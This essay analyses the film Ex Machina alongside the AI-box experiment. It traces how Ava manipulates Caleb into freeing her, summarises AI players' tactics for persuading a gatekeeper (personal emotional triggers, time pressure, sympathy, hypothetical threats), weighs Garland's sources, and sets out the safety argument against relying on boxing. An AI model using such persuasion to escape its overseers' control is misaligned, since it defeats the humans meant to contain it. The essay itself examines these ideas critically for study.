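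Yudkowsky and Nathan both set up a test in which a keeper might give in, but Yudkowsky was testing the keeper's resistance and Nathan is testing Ava's ability to overcome it. Nathan hopes she will succeed, so he looked for a lonely young man with a conscience, whereas Yudkowsky played against people who were sure they could refuse. Caleb suspects that Nathan also designed Ava's face from Caleb's pornography searches, and Nathan doesn't deny it. Ava's success against Caleb is therefore very weak evidence of how she would do against someone who had been warned.

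It also isn't clear that the test measures what Nathan says it does. He argues that Ava had to use self-awareness, imagination, manipulation, sexuality and empathy to escape, and that this is what true AI means. But early in the week Caleb points out that playing chess against a computer will show whether it makes good moves, not whether it knows what chess is. Winning Caleb over is the equivalent of a very good move, and it leaves the same doubt about what Ava understands or feels. Nathan raises the chess problem himself on the last day, when he asks how anyone could tell a real emotion from a simulated one. His test shows that Ava can get a man to help her escape, but it doesn't answer that question.

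Nathan ought to find Ava's success with Caleb alarming, because he is the next person she has to get past. He calls the test a success while she is still behind the glass, so his test only requires her to persuade Caleb, not to leave the building. He then has to step in before Caleb can act. Containing Ava therefore depends on Nathan as an unseen second guard, and he takes the job lightly.

Nathan's camera records the plan, so he refuses Caleb's drink and considers the matter settled. Because Caleb described the plan in the future tense, Nathan assumes he has yet to act, but Caleb has already done his part.

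Nathan could have worked this out. The night before, he woke up drunk and couldn't find his keycard, and Caleb handed it to him and said Nathan had dropped it. The next morning, Nathan watched a recording of Caleb cutting his own arm and breaking a mirror. These events might have led him to check what had happened on his computer overnight, but there is no sign that he did.

Nathan could have stopped the escape without discovering the change to the locks. He knew from the recording that Ava would cause a power failure at ten o'clock, yet he left her the plate she needed to do it. When the lights go out, which is the one remaining step in the escape, he jokes that it must be ten and that Ava will be wondering where Caleb is.

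Some of this is carelessness, and a more sober man might have done better. But part of the trouble is that Nathan is both the guard and the experimenter, and as the experimenter he wants the plot to go ahead. Confronting Caleb after the first lie, or locking away the card, would have spoiled his result. As Ava became more convincing, the experiment was going better but was also more dangerous to continue, and nobody else was in a position to stop it.

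Nathan also has no backup. He runs after Ava with a metal bar, and when that fails there is no alarm, no colleague and no one outside who knows that an AI has left the building. In the draft, the helicopter pilot has never met Nathan. The pilot finds a young woman at the landing site where he expected Caleb, talks to her briefly, and opens the passenger door.

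## How Ava persuades Caleb

Ava takes most of a week to persuade Caleb, whereas the pilot opens a door for her after one short conversation. On-screen captions number their sessions, which makes it fairly easy to follow what changes Caleb's mind and when.

### The sessions

Ava does very little in the first session. She says she has never met anyone new, only Nathan, and Caleb replies that his position is similar because he has never met anyone like her. He checks that she understands the phrase "break the ice", and she does. She volunteers that she is "one", and when he asks whether she means a year or a day, she repeats "one". He leaves thinking she is amazing and wanting to see her again.

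Over beers, Caleb starts to reason aloud about how Ava's language system might work. Nathan stops him and asks how he feels about her, "nothing analytical". The next morning, Nathan tells him to drop the textbook approach and consider how Ava feels about him. Nathan has shifted Caleb's attention from whether Ava thinks to whether she likes him before she has asked him for anything.

In the second session Ava shows Caleb an abstract drawing and says she never knows what her drawings are of. He suggests drawing something specific. When she asks what, he says it's her decision and he is interested to see what she'll choose. Soon afterwards she complains that their conversations are one-sided. He asks where he should start, and she repeats what he said about the drawing. Her questions move quickly from his job to whether he is single, then to his family, and finally to Nathan. She asks whether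 Nathan is his friend, and then whether he is a good friend, and Caleb has to admit that they have only just met. Right after this admission, the power fails and Ava tells him not to trust Nathan.

In Garland's draft, Ava then puts her hand to the glass and says "Trust me." The dialogue published by Scraps from the Loft does not include this line. In the film, she tells Caleb only whom to distrust, and he decides for himself that he can trust her.

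At dinner, Caleb tells Nathan that Ava's joke is the best sign of intelligence he has seen, because she could only have made it if she was aware of her own mind and of his. The inference is reasonable, but he doesn't mention that an AI that is aware of his mind can also manipulate him. When Nathan asks about the power cut, Caleb covers for her, although she never asked him to. After that, he can't fully report her behaviour without admitting that he lied.

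Ava begins the third session by showing Caleb a picture of something specific, which in the draft is the garden she can see but can't enter. Caleb asks whether she has ever been outside. She suggests they visit a traffic intersection together, and he jokes that it's a date. She takes the joke seriously, and a minute later she comes back in a dress and tells him this is what she would wear on their date. She says she can tell from his "micro expressions" that he is attracted to her, and that at night she hopes he is watching her on the cameras.

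Caleb now half believes that Ava wants him, but he is wary enough to ask Nathan, the one person who might know, whether her sexuality is a trick, like a stage magician's attractive assistant. Nathan says that Ava isn't pretending and that of course she has a crush on Caleb, because he is the first man she has met apart from Nathan, who is like a father to her. In the draft, Nathan partly takes this back when he shows Caleb the laboratory where he built her. He concedes that her sexuality is a distraction and says that she is just a machine. In the film, the laboratory visit comes before the third session, and Nathan doesn't give this warning.

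Caleb opens the fourth session with a thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every fact about colour but has spent her whole life in a black and white room. When someone opens the door, she walks out, sees a blue sky and learns what colour looks like. Caleb means to explain how a human mind differs from a computer, but he doesn't seem to notice the parallel between Mary's release and Ava's own captivity.

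When Ava cuts the power, Caleb suggests that Nathan may be staging the blackouts to spy on them. She admits that she causes them. Caleb could report this and end the only privacy she has, but the risk is modest because he has already lied for her. He then confronts Nathan about his lies. Nathan admits that the staff competition was a smokescreen, then flatters Caleb by claiming to have picked him as the company's most talented coder, which is another lie. Caleb has now confirmed Ava's warning for himself.

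That night he watches on his silent television as Nathan tears up one of her drawings.

In the fifth session Ava tests Caleb, warning him that she will know if he lies. She catches him giving false answers about his favourite colour and his earliest memory, then asks whether he is a good person. He laughs and tries to stop the test, but she won't let him, and he says he thinks so. She then asks what will happen to her if she fails his test. The order of the questions is clever, whether or not she planned it, because he has just said he thinks he is good and now has to tell her that someone may switch her off and that it isn't up to him.

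A review in Scientific American suggests that Ava seems to know what failing the test would mean for her. If so, she may be asking Caleb about it to influence him, and she may also be frightened.

Ava cuts the power, tells Caleb she wants to be with him, and asks whether he wants to be with her. In the film, the conversation moves on before he answers. In the draft, he says yes, then tells her to ask him whether he can outsmart Nathan. She does, and he says he can. In this version, Caleb is therefore also motivated by rivalry with Nathan, whom he has compared to Mozart.

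When Nathan later explains what he does with old models, Caleb offers him another drink before the conversation is over. Once Nathan has passed out, Caleb takes the keycard. In the draft, he rewrites the power protocols before he notices the folder of recordings of earlier robots. If the film follows the same order, the recordings can't have persuaded him to change the locks, and at most could have stopped him from changing them back.

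By the sixth session, Ava has mostly persuaded Caleb. She tells him she waited for him all the previous afternoon and night and thought she wouldn't see him again. Once the cameras are off, he tells her to just listen, and she agrees to his plan.

The film labels one more meeting as the seventh session. Nathan is dead by then, and Ava asks Caleb, "Will you stay here?"

### What Ava does and what others do for her

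Nathan made Ava's task much easier by choosing someone who was likely to help her. Roess (2016), in *Old Answers to New Questions*, a review of the film for PsycCRITIQUES, likens Nathan's test to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people do better if both cooperate but each is tempted to betray the other. Roess cites research in which empathy led some players, but not others, to act against their own interests for the other player's sake. Nathan therefore needed someone who would take a risk to do what he thought was right. He chose Caleb after searching his employees' online behaviour for signs of moral character and suggestibility.

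Ava's persuasion therefore depends on Caleb's conscience as well as his loneliness. A lonely man without much of a conscience might have enjoyed her attention all week and then gone home, or wanted to keep her where she was. Nathan needed someone with both qualities, and he tells Caleb he is "a good kid" with "a moral compass".

Ava is good at reading people, but this skill also came from Nathan, not from studying Caleb. Nathan tells Caleb that he secretly switched on the microphones and cameras of the world's mobile phones to teach an AI facial expressions, and that he built Ava's mind from Blue Book's records of how people think.

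Nathan's cruelty also helps Ava, and he stages at least some of it. He says he tore the drawing so that she could use it as evidence of his cruelty and of her love for Caleb. Tearing it also distracted Ava and Caleb while he hid the battery-powered camera in her room. He is cruel when he isn't staging it, too. He swears at Kyoko for spilling wine, and in the recordings described in the draft, he drags one robot's limp body to a charging plate while another rocks back and forth with her head bowed.

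Caleb also misses a warning because the television in his room has no sound. After Nathan comments on the drawing, Ava asks Nathan whether it is strange to have made something that hates him. Caleb hears this only when Nathan plays him the recording, after Caleb has changed the locks. Had he heard it earlier, he could have sympathised with her hatred and still wondered what she might do to Nathan once the doors were open.

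Most of what Caleb believes by the end is true, and Ava is not the source of all of it.

| What Caleb believes | Where he gets it | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| Nathan has been lying to him | Ava, then Nathan's own admission | Yes |
| Ava causes the power cuts | Ava | Yes |
| Nathan will erase Ava's memories | Nathan | Yes, if Nathan means what he says |
| Nathan kept earlier robots captive | Nathan's recordings | Yes |
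| Ava cares about him | Ava, with Nathan's assurance | The film never settles it |
| Ava will leave with him | Mostly his own plan | No |

Most of Ava's statements that Caleb could check were accurate, so he might well have trusted her more if someone had checked each one for him. His worst mistake is about what she will do next, and even there it's hard to find an outright lie. She talks of going on a date and says she wants to be with him. But when he lays out a plan for them to walk out together, he asks her only to cut the power. She agrees only to that, and lets him go on believing that they will leave together.

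Roess thinks an AI as capable as Ava would not have abandoned her only ally. He points to computer simulations in which people or programs play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, where strategies that return favours and sometimes forgive a betrayal generally win. But reciprocity helps when the players expect to meet again, and Ava can make sure that she and Caleb never do. Caleb is also, as far as anyone can tell, the only living person who knows what she is. However, in the draft her battery lasts twenty-six hours, and a friendly programmer could help her find somewhere to charge it in a world she has never seen. Caleb's guess that she would not abandon him was reasonable, but he didn't realise he was risking his life on it.

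### When a keeper should say yes

A simple inequality helps to separate Ava's contribution from Nathan's. It is an original illustration with made-up numbers, and neither Garland nor Yudkowsky proposed it. Suppose that a keeper releases an AI when

p × B > (1 − p) × H

Here p is his confidence that releasing the AI is right, B is the good it does if he is right, and H is the harm it does if he is wrong. He releases the AI when p is greater than H / (B + H).

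Suppose that after the fifth session, before Nathan mentions the next model, Caleb is 60% confident that letting Ava out would be right. He values her no longer having to live in one apartment at 10. If he is wrong, he loses his job, breaks a legal agreement and sets loose a machine he met a few days ago, which we can count as a loss of 40. The expected benefit is 0.6 × 10 = 6 and the expected loss is 0.4 × 40 = 16, so he leaves her where she is. He would need to be more than 80% confident to let her out.

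Then Nathan says he will erase Ava's memories. Caleb now thinks her life depends on him, so the benefit of release rises from 10 to, say, 100. The left side is now 60 and the right side is still 16, so he lets her out. He is no more confident in Ava than before, but the confidence he needs to release her has fallen from 80% to about 29%.

Ava's five sessions still matter in this example because they raise Caleb's confidence far enough that he frees her once Nathan's remark lowers the amount he needs. If Caleb had been only 20% confident, the comparison after the remark would have been 20 against 32, and she would have stayed in.

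The result also depends on how much harm Caleb can imagine. If he had foreseen Nathan's death and his own imprisonment and put the harm at 1,000, the right side would have been 400, and even the threat to Ava's life wouldn't have persuaded him. He comes near the subject only once, when he asks Ava where she would go if she went outside, and she says she would like to watch people at an intersection. Caleb never worries about an unfriendly AI. A reader of pinkgothic's log wrote that, if they had that worry, they would never have acted as the gatekeeper did, which amounts to setting a high value for the harm.

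One of Tuxedage's readers argued that a keeper in these games can think of endless reasons for and against release, and that an AI will pick the ones that suit it. A keeper who considers only those reasons can weigh them correctly and still make the wrong decision. Ava talks about her loneliness and her fear of being switched off, and leaves Caleb to think of the dangers of releasing her.

Real people don't decide this way. Caleb's wish to be with Ava probably affects his estimate of the good he would do, and it may also raise his confidence. The inequality also assumes that he is willing to weigh the decision at all. Tuxedage advises gatekeepers to commit beforehand to refusing, whatever happens in the game, and reminds them that "illogic is on your side". A gatekeeper who follows this advice never makes the calculation, so the AI player can't win by changing the numbers. In real life, though,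 the same gatekeeper would also refuse when release was right.

### Appeals in the games and in the film

AI players have revealed little about their methods, but Tuxedage has given general advice, and much of it would suit Ava.

Tuxedage doubts that any easy trigger works on everyone and tells AI players to look for a difficult one that works on their particular gatekeeper. Another commenter in the same discussion claims that strong AI players usually win by finding personal information about the gatekeeper and using it to break him emotionally. Ava is gentler than this description suggests, but she spends the second session collecting the same kind of information about Caleb. In the fifth session she asks Caleb, an orphan, about his earliest memory, and he tells her about a sound that he thinks is his mother's voice.

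Ava also uses sympathy, as AI players do in the box experiment. Tuxedage suspects that good novelists would make good AI players because they can make people feel for a character, and warns gatekeepers to resist any empathy with the AI or the person playing it. Caleb gets no such warning, and Nathan comes close to giving him the opposite advice by repeatedly asking about his feelings.

Ava makes her most explicit argument, a moral one, when she asks why anyone should be able to switch her off. A reader of Tuxedage's account suggested that sensible people who would ignore elaborate calculations might still listen to a plea that it is wrong to imprison someone who has done nothing. Caleb listens to this kind of plea in the film.

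AI players also try to hurry the gatekeeper. Tuxedage describes the game as a race to get through as many lines of attack as possible, and advises AI players to leave the gatekeeper no time to think. Ava has days and doesn't rush until near the end. Her private conversations are short because the power soon comes back, so Caleb has little chance to question what she says. But Nathan sets the real deadline, because he is planning the next model and has arranged for a helicopter to take Caleb home at the end of the week.

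Another of Tuxedage's methods, a last resort, depended on making the gatekeeper lose his sense of reality. Caleb reaches something like this state when he cuts his arm to see whether he is a robot. Ava doesn't directly cause it, and she doesn't need it, because he has already changed the locks.

Ava doesn't use several of the appeals that people expect from a boxed AI. She never offers Caleb a cure for a disease, for example. One of Tuxedage's readers thought such a bargain would end in stalemate, since the keeper could take the cure and refuse to open the box, while the AI could promise to behave and then break its word. Ava avoids this problem by not bargaining. She seems to offer Caleb her company, which he can't have until she is out.

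Ava doesn't threaten Caleb. LessWrong's *AI Boxing (Containment)* describes a speculative threat in which the AI says it will torture millions of conscious copies of its keeper, all starting in his exact situation, so he has to wonder whether he is one of them. Such a threat would be out of place in a love story, and it might have reminded Caleb that Ava could be dangerous.

Ava asks for help for herself, and Caleb never has to consider the future of humanity. She does not argue that, since someone else will soon build a worse AI, keeping her locked up achieves nothing. Nathan tells Caleb that strong AI has been inevitable for decades and that the model after Ava will be the real breakthrough. A boxed AI with global ambitions could use both claims to argue for its release.

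### Face, voice and body

Yudkowsky made a stronger claim than the film illustrates. The web page *AI-Box Experiment* quotes his view that "a transhuman can take over a human mind through a text-only terminal." Ava has a face, a voice and a body, and it isn't obvious how much of her success depends on them.

At first, Ava's body makes it harder for her to persuade Caleb, because Nathan shows him the machinery so that he can't forget she is a robot. Someone reading her words on a screen could forget it more easily. This changes in the third session, when she covers the machinery with clothes. Caleb no longer sees it, though he still knows she is a robot.

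Ava's appearance clearly matters to the romance. Caleb asks why Nathan didn't make her a grey box, and the most important question about her body is probably whether Caleb would have freed a grey box. Viewers can't tell from the film, because every robot he sees looks like a woman. He might have pitied a box that asked not to die, but he is very unlikely to have watched it on his television at night, as he watches Ava.

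The hours Caleb spends watching Ava on the television give her another advantage that she would lose if they could communicate only by text. In the draft, he watches her draw on his first night there, and later he tries to stay awake to watch over her. She can influence him while he is alone in his room and neither of them is speaking. An AI player in a text game can affect the gatekeeper only while they are typing, unless the gatekeeper keeps thinking about the conversation afterwards.

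The glass also lets Ava see Caleb, which may help her more than being seen. She can tell when she has embarrassed him or when he is lying, as he does when he says his favourite colour is red, and she can adjust what she says. If they communicated only by text, she would have just his words and perhaps the length of his pauses. He could think before replying, and he could lie more easily.

Even so, much of what persuades Caleb would still work in text. Ava could still type that Nathan was lying, and Caleb could still discover that she was right. She could ask about his family, or why anyone should be allowed to switch her off. The gatekeepers who gave in during the text games never saw a face, although their opponents were human and some knew them well.

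The film therefore doesn't test the claim about text. It could mislead viewers into thinking that Ava is dangerous because of her looks and that a plain terminal would have been safe. If Nathan had let Caleb talk to Ava only by keyboard, he would have removed her ability to detect Caleb's lies and much of the romance. But he would presumably still have told Caleb that he was going to erase her, which would have given Caleb a reason to free her.

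## Whether the film drew on the AI-box experiment

The film breaks nearly all of the experiment's rules, so comparing the two can't show whether Garland had heard of the experiment. He could have thought of the glass wall without reading Yudkowsky's message. He could also easily have read it and replaced the text channel with a glass wall, because a two-hour typed conversation would make a dull film.

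Better evidence has to come from the people who made the film. Either a statement by Garland that he knew about the games or an early draft that used Yudkowsky's terms would nearly settle the question. An adviser could say whether boxing came up while Garland was writing. A reading list that included Yudkowsky would show only that Garland had the chance to borrow from him. The undated draft that A24 put online is too similar to the finished film to help much. The remaining sources are Garland's interviews, one adviser's testimony and a published list of influences.

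### Garland's account

Garland described the film's origins in *The Inner Lives of Robots*, an April 2015 interview in Scientific American. A friend of his who knows a lot about neuroscience agrees with the physicist Roger Penrose that machines can never be sentient. Garland instinctively disliked this view but couldn't argue against it, so he began reading about AI. Eventually he found *Embodiment and the Inner Life* by Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London. In Garland's summary, Shanahan proposes treating consciousness as physical until a metaphysical obstacle turns up, and doubts that one will. The idea for the film came to Garland while he was trying to follow arguments like this.

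He told much the same story elsewhere. In Engadget's *'Ex Machina' director embraces the rise of superintelligent AI*, he says he and his friend got stuck on qualia, the felt qualities of experience, which Garland came to suspect might not exist. In CBR's *Filmmaker Garland Discusses Decades Long Road to Creating Ex Machina*, he traces his interest to about age twelve, when he wrote small programs that exchanged greetings with him on a home computer. He knew the machine wasn't alive, but it felt as if it might be. In Interview's *Alex Garland*, he says he thought his friend was wrong "because we are machines."

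Garland started from the question of whether a machine can have a mind. That explains why Caleb comes to the house as an examiner, but not why Ava escapes. In 2002 Yudkowsky was asking whether people could keep a machine locked up, and his argument applies even if the machine feels nothing. Garland told CBR that the idea for the film emerged "just like a sort of pop", but he didn't say whether it included the locked room or the ending, so the AI-box experiment could have influenced either.

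The film's escaping captive could also have come from the thought experiments that Garland does name. In a 2020 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he says the film contains "lots of name checks" of existing thought experiments, and mentions Plato's cave and Mary's room. Plato's prisoners have spent their lives chained up watching shadows on a wall, until one leaves the cave and sees the sun. Mary, whom the philosopher Frank Jackson introduced in 1982, is confined to a black and white room and then leaves it. Anyone who reads about qualia soon comes across Mary, so Garland may well have had her in mind before he had a plot. The visitor who asks the questions could have come from the Turing test.

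Neither Mary nor Plato's prisoner has to persuade anyone to open the door, though, so Garland had to find Ava's persuasion somewhere else or invent it. He may have arrived at it simply by taking her side, because a conscious prisoner with one visitor and no tools has few ways to escape. In Popular Science's *Writer/Director Alex Garland Discusses His Latest AI-Inspired Film 'Ex Machina'*, he describes her as an imprisoned creature who has to act in a way that helps her escape, and says her actions look more reasonable if you see her as "a woman in a glass box."

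### Shanahan and the other readers

Shanahan described his part in Y Combinator's *Ex Machina's Scientific Advisor* (2017). Garland emailed him unprompted to say that the book had helped him crystallise the ideas in a script he was writing. Before they met for lunch, Shanahan read the script, which he says was "already 95% done". Asked whether he coached Garland on the stages of Caleb's test, he says he had no input on that side. He corrected a few small phrases, and he thinks his main contribution was probably the book. This matches a shorter account he had given earlier on a podcast from the investment firm a16z.

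If Shanahan remembers correctly, he didn't put the escape into the plot. His book might have suggested it, but he describes the book as heavily influenced by the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. He hopes the book's influence shows in how Caleb comes to treat Ava as conscious, by spending time with her rather than by reasoning, and that idea has nothing to do with captivity.

Shanahan's one objection to an early cut was that Ava's smile to herself as she leaves the house was too human. Garland kept the smile, and Shanahan supposes he wanted it as a sign that she is conscious in the way people are, since nobody is there to see it. The published script also has a direction, which Garland dropped from the film, to show the helicopter pilot as Ava perceives him, with facial recognition data fluttering across the screen. Shanahan thinks this would have made her seem much more alien. He says he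 and Garland talked about what kind of mind Ava has, but he doesn't mention talking about how to contain her.

Garland also showed the script to other people, one of whom pointed out that a real Turing test needs blind controls. Garland responded by writing the speech in which Nathan says Ava would easily pass the ordinary version. Shanahan admires that speech and calls its idea "the Garland test", but he doesn't claim any part in it, so the comment probably came from someone else, who had more effect on the script than he did.

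In *Alex Garland is fine with not having answers for Ex Machina's questions*, Robinson (2015) quotes Garland as telling the people who read his script to test it and not to look for excuses to keep what was wrong. According to Lightspeed's *Alex Garland*, he asked some of them about its gender politics as well as its science. He told Gizmodo Australia that they included people working in the field and authors whose books he had drawn on. Any of them might have known about Yudkowsky's games. But Garland had already written a script when he consulted them, and someone checking it for mistakes is much more likely to suggest a new speech than a new ending.

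### The dates

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March and July 2002 | Yudkowsky plays his first two games |
| 2010 | Shanahan publishes *Embodiment and the Inner Life* |
| 2010 or 2011 | Garland reads it in South Africa and writes down the idea |
| About 2012 | Garland finishes *Dredd* and returns to the idea |
| July 2013 | Filming begins |
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
| December 2014 | The film premieres |
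| January 2015 | AI researchers meet in Puerto Rico and issue a letter |

The third and fourth dates are estimates. Garland says he read Shanahan's book while preparing to shoot *Dredd*, the 2012 film he wrote and produced. He wrote the idea down quickly, put it aside for a year and a half or two years, and went back to it when he had nearly finished *Dredd*.

Yudkowsky's account of the games had therefore been public for at least eight years when Garland had his idea. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out too late to influence the script, though his earlier papers about the dangers of AI could have done so.

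Garland knew something about AI safety by April 2015, when he brought up the Puerto Rico letter himself and objected that a self-aware AI would have rights. But the Puerto Rico meeting took place after the film's premiere, so his remark doesn't show what he knew when he was writing the script.

Garland also told Scientific American that he had been working on the film for about fifteen years, which would mean he started around 2000, before Yudkowsky had run the AI-box experiment with anyone. This can't be literally true if the idea came to him while he was reading a book from 2010. Perhaps he was counting the years of argument with his friend. His dates are probably approximate, since he told Lightspeed that he doesn't trust his memory and has remembered two people being present when there were six.

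### What his silence is worth

Garland doesn't mention Yudkowsky, Bostrom or the AI-box experiment in any of eight interviews from around the time of the American release. Seven are in Scientific American, Engadget, CBR, Popular Science, Gizmodo Australia, Lightspeed and Robinson's article. In the eighth, Britt's *Ex Machina Writer/Director Alex Garland Talks Robots, Consciousness and Jackson Pollock*, Garland says his general influences in science fiction are "all-pre 1980".

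Garland's silence about Yudkowsky's experiment is some evidence that he did not knowingly use it, because he credits other influences freely and would have had no obvious reason to hide this one. He repeatedly names Shanahan. During editing, he offered Shanahan a window on one of the film's computer screens and suggested hiding a reference to Shanahan's book there. Shanahan wrote a short program that calculates prime numbers and uses them to print the book's ISBN. The program appears on screen while Caleb is reprogramming the locks. Caleb also explains Mary's room aloud, and the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction traces the name of Nathan's company at least partly to Wittgenstein's *Blue and Brown Books*.

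But the eight interviews aren't independent of one another. Garland gave them to promote the film and was mostly answering similar questions, and he admitted to Britt that interviewees have ready answers to reach for. None of the interviewers asked him about Yudkowsky. He may also have said more in other interviews, screening Q&As or the disc extras, and a single sentence there could be stronger evidence than all his omissions in these eight.

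Some made-up numbers illustrate how much Garland's silence matters. Suppose that, before considering the interviews, there is a 20% chance that he knowingly borrowed from Yudkowsky, and that if he had, there is a 60% chance he would have said so in one of them. Out of 100 directors in his position, 20 would have borrowed and 12 of those would have said so. That leaves 8 borrowers among the 88 who said nothing, so the chance that Garland borrowed falls to about 9%. If a borrower had only a 20% chance of mentioning it, the figure would fall only to about 17%.

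### Indirect routes

Garland might also have picked up the idea without knowing where it came from, most plausibly through Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer who predicts that machines will soon match and then surpass human intelligence. Esquire's *Liked Ex Machina?* (2015) published Garland's list of the books and films that influenced *Ex Machina*. Anders writes in *The Books About Artificial Intelligence That You MUST Read* that the list includes two books by Kurzweil, one by Penrose, a guide to machine language, something by Wittgenstein, and a profile of Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. The films are *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Altered States*.

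Anders's summary of Garland's reading list doesn't mention Yudkowsky or Bostrom, but it also omits Shanahan, whose book Garland credits more than any other. Evidently, either Anders left things out or Garland's list was incomplete. The profile of Hassabis also appears to date from early 2015, when the film was already finished, so Garland may have read some of the listed works after making it.

Anders doesn't name the Kurzweil books. A book about machines overtaking people could easily have described Yudkowsky's game or Vinge's older story of the prisoner. But Garland's comments on Kurzweil concern other subjects. He told Gizmodo Australia that Kurzweil's prediction of when strong AI will arrive is too optimistic, and Esquire's article discusses Kurzweil's hope that people will escape death by uploading their minds. Until someone finds a passage about boxing in a book that Garland had read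 by 2012, it is only possible that he learned of the idea through Kurzweil.

In *Filmmaker Alex Garland Humanizes the Machine* (2015), Garland also says that part of the film came from identifying "a generalized sense of anxiety" about AI in public statements, books and films. Yudkowsky had spent years trying to make people anxious about AI and may have contributed to this mood. But the mood doesn't explain the film's plot, and Garland says he didn't share it. He told *Interview* that most stories about AI come from anxiety and that his came from the opposite.

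Garland couldn't rule out an influence he had forgotten, and he would probably admit that. He told Robinson that a thought can come into his head while he is washing dishes without his knowing why. If he had once read a paragraph about the AI-box experiment and forgotten it, his account of the film's origins could be honest and still omit the experiment.

### An old plot

The likeness is less surprising because people have been telling stories about a captive who talks his way out for thousands of years. In Greek myth, Theseus goes to Crete as one of the young Athenians sent to die in the labyrinth. Ariadne, the king's daughter, falls in love with him and gives him the thread that gets him out. She sails away with him, and in most versions he abandons her on an island. Caleb plays much the same part as Ariadne, including being abandoned, which isn't part of Yudkowsky's game.

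Reviewers have found older sources for the robots. The fantasy and science fiction magazine F&SF compares the film to a tale by the German Romantic writer E. T. A. Hoffmann, in which a young man looks at a clockwork figure through special glasses, sees a real girl and falls for her. *Ex Machina (2014, Director Alex Garland)*, an essay on the film, likens Nathan to the scientists in the Frankenstein films and says that people have often noticed parallels with *Frankenstein*, in which a maker's creation turns on him.

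Science fiction had also featured captive AIs before 2002. In William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984), an AI manipulates a group of people into removing its restraints. So even if Garland borrowed the idea of an AI that gets people to free it, he need not have borrowed it from Yudkowsky.

Unusual details shared by the film and the experiment would be better evidence of copying than a shared outline, but the film has no such details. Caleb doesn't swear at the start that nothing could make him release Ava, or bet Nathan ten dollars on it. Either would have made Yudkowsky the obvious source.

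### The supposed likeness to Yudkowsky

One anonymous user of LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded, did claim a direct connection. In a short post recommending the film, the user wrote that one main character's resemblance to Yudkowsky was "probably not coincidental." The user gave no evidence and didn't name the character, perhaps to avoid giving away the plot. Nobody who replied discussed the claim.

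The user most likely meant Nathan, who is bearded and talks confidently about the future of AI. But Nathan is a hard-drinking billionaire who secretly builds a dangerous AI, which is roughly what Yudkowsky has spent his career warning against. Other viewers compared Nathan to different people, and the interviewer for Popular Science called him "Elon Musk-like". If the user meant the character who does what Yudkowsky did in the games, that would be Ava.

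Even if the physical likeness is real, it might not have been Garland's idea. He told Robinson that he tries to let actors make decisions about their characters, so the beard may have been Oscar Isaac's choice. *Interview with Ex Machina director Alex Garland*, by another LessWrong user, links to the Engadget interview, in which Garland explains where the film came from.

### Which explanation the record favours

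Garland most likely arrived at the scenario independently of Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment. He and Shanahan agree about how the film began, and they gave their accounts two years apart. Garland could have built the film from the thought experiments he names and a very old kind of story. The main weakness of this explanation is that he never says where he got the idea for the escape.

Indirect influence is less likely but still quite possible. Garland has said he read everything he could about AI, and the boxing argument had been in circulation since at least 1993. He could have picked it up from a book or a conversation without ever hearing Yudkowsky's name. This would be hard to disprove, which is a reason not to give it much weight.

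Direct borrowing is the least likely of the three. The dates allow it, but nothing Garland or Shanahan says supports it, and neither does the anonymous post. The note Garland wrote in South Africa could change this assessment if he still has it, since he wrote it before any adviser had seen the script and before anyone had asked him where the idea came from.

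## How AI safety writers have used the film

People who write about AI have used *Ex Machina* to explain why boxing might fail. The argument is older than the film and doesn't depend on it.

### The argument against relying on a box

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI is useful only if it communicates something to people.
2. What it communicates can change what those people do.
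3. A more capable mind would be better at choosing what to communicate in order to get what it wants.

*Conclusion:* boxing can supplement safe motives, but it can't replace them.

Bostrom gives the best-known version in *Superintelligence*, where he recommends capability control only as a supplement to methods that shape what the AI wants. The philosopher David Chalmers had argued in 2010 that a box that let no information out would be useless to its builders. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who published a 2012 paper on confining AI, suspects that a system becomes more likely to escape as its intelligence increases. Later technical papers on containment also cite the box games as evidence that human keepers are a weak point.

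Developers can't avoid the first premise without giving up what they built the AI for, but they can limit how much the AI can say. Bostrom discusses an *oracle*, an AI that only answers questions, including a version that answers only yes or no. A thousand such answers contain at most a thousand bits. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated that English carries roughly one bit per letter, so the thousand answers could hold about as much as one long paragraph. That leaves the AI little room to plead for its freedom, but also little room to explain how to cure a disease, and an engineer who acts on a false "yes" can still do harm. An oracle that writes in sentences is more useful but harder to contain. According to LessWrong's page on boxing, even showing people strings of text carries some risk.

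Few people would deny the second premise. The third is more open to doubt, because being better at persuasion doesn't guarantee success against everybody. A perfect player of noughts and crosses can't beat a careful one, and a gatekeeper who always types "No" has a similar defence. But he can ignore the AI because he wants nothing from it. Engineers who ask an AI to design a drug intend to read the answer and act on it, so they can't ignore everything it writes. In this respect, the box games are easier for the gatekeeper than real work with a boxed AI would be.

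Boxing still has some use under this conclusion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that developers give an AI dangerous motives, and a 50% chance that an AI with such motives escapes its box. The chance that a dangerous AI gets loose is then 5%, half of what it would be without a box. If a more capable AI could escape 95% of the time, the chance would be 9.5%, and the box would achieve almost nothing. Developers can also lose the benefit of a box by trusting it too much. If they take less care over the AI's motives and the chance of dangerous ones rises to 20%, a box that holds half the time leaves a 10% chance that a dangerous AI gets loose, the same as if they had kept their original level of care and used no box.

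### Who has used the film this way

There are few documented uses of *Ex Machina* for this argument, and most come from commentators and explainers. This is partly because the main statements of the argument were already in print when the film came out.

The technology writer Azeem Azhar comes closest to Bostrom's views. In his April 2015 essay *Rethinking Ex Machina*, he argued that the film is a pessimistic story and only seems to be about a robot who wants to be human. He saw it as in line with Bostrom's warning that people will find it hard to control an AI that plans strategically, or to know what it would do if it were free.

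The ending supports Azhar's reading. Ava goes to a busy intersection, as she had told Caleb she wanted to, so she was apparently honest about a harmless wish. But Caleb failed to predict what she would do to people on the way there. A keeper could therefore correctly learn what an AI wanted and still be badly wrong about whether it was safe to release.

Metavert's *Ex Machina*, an undated web page about the film, explicitly draws the parallel with boxing. It describes Nathan's approach to safety as physical containment, with a locked room, restricted network access and a power supply controlled from outside. It says the film "demonstrates why it fails", since a sufficiently intelligent system will find and exploit any channel of influence it has. Ava's channel is the psychological weakness of the people who control her confinement.

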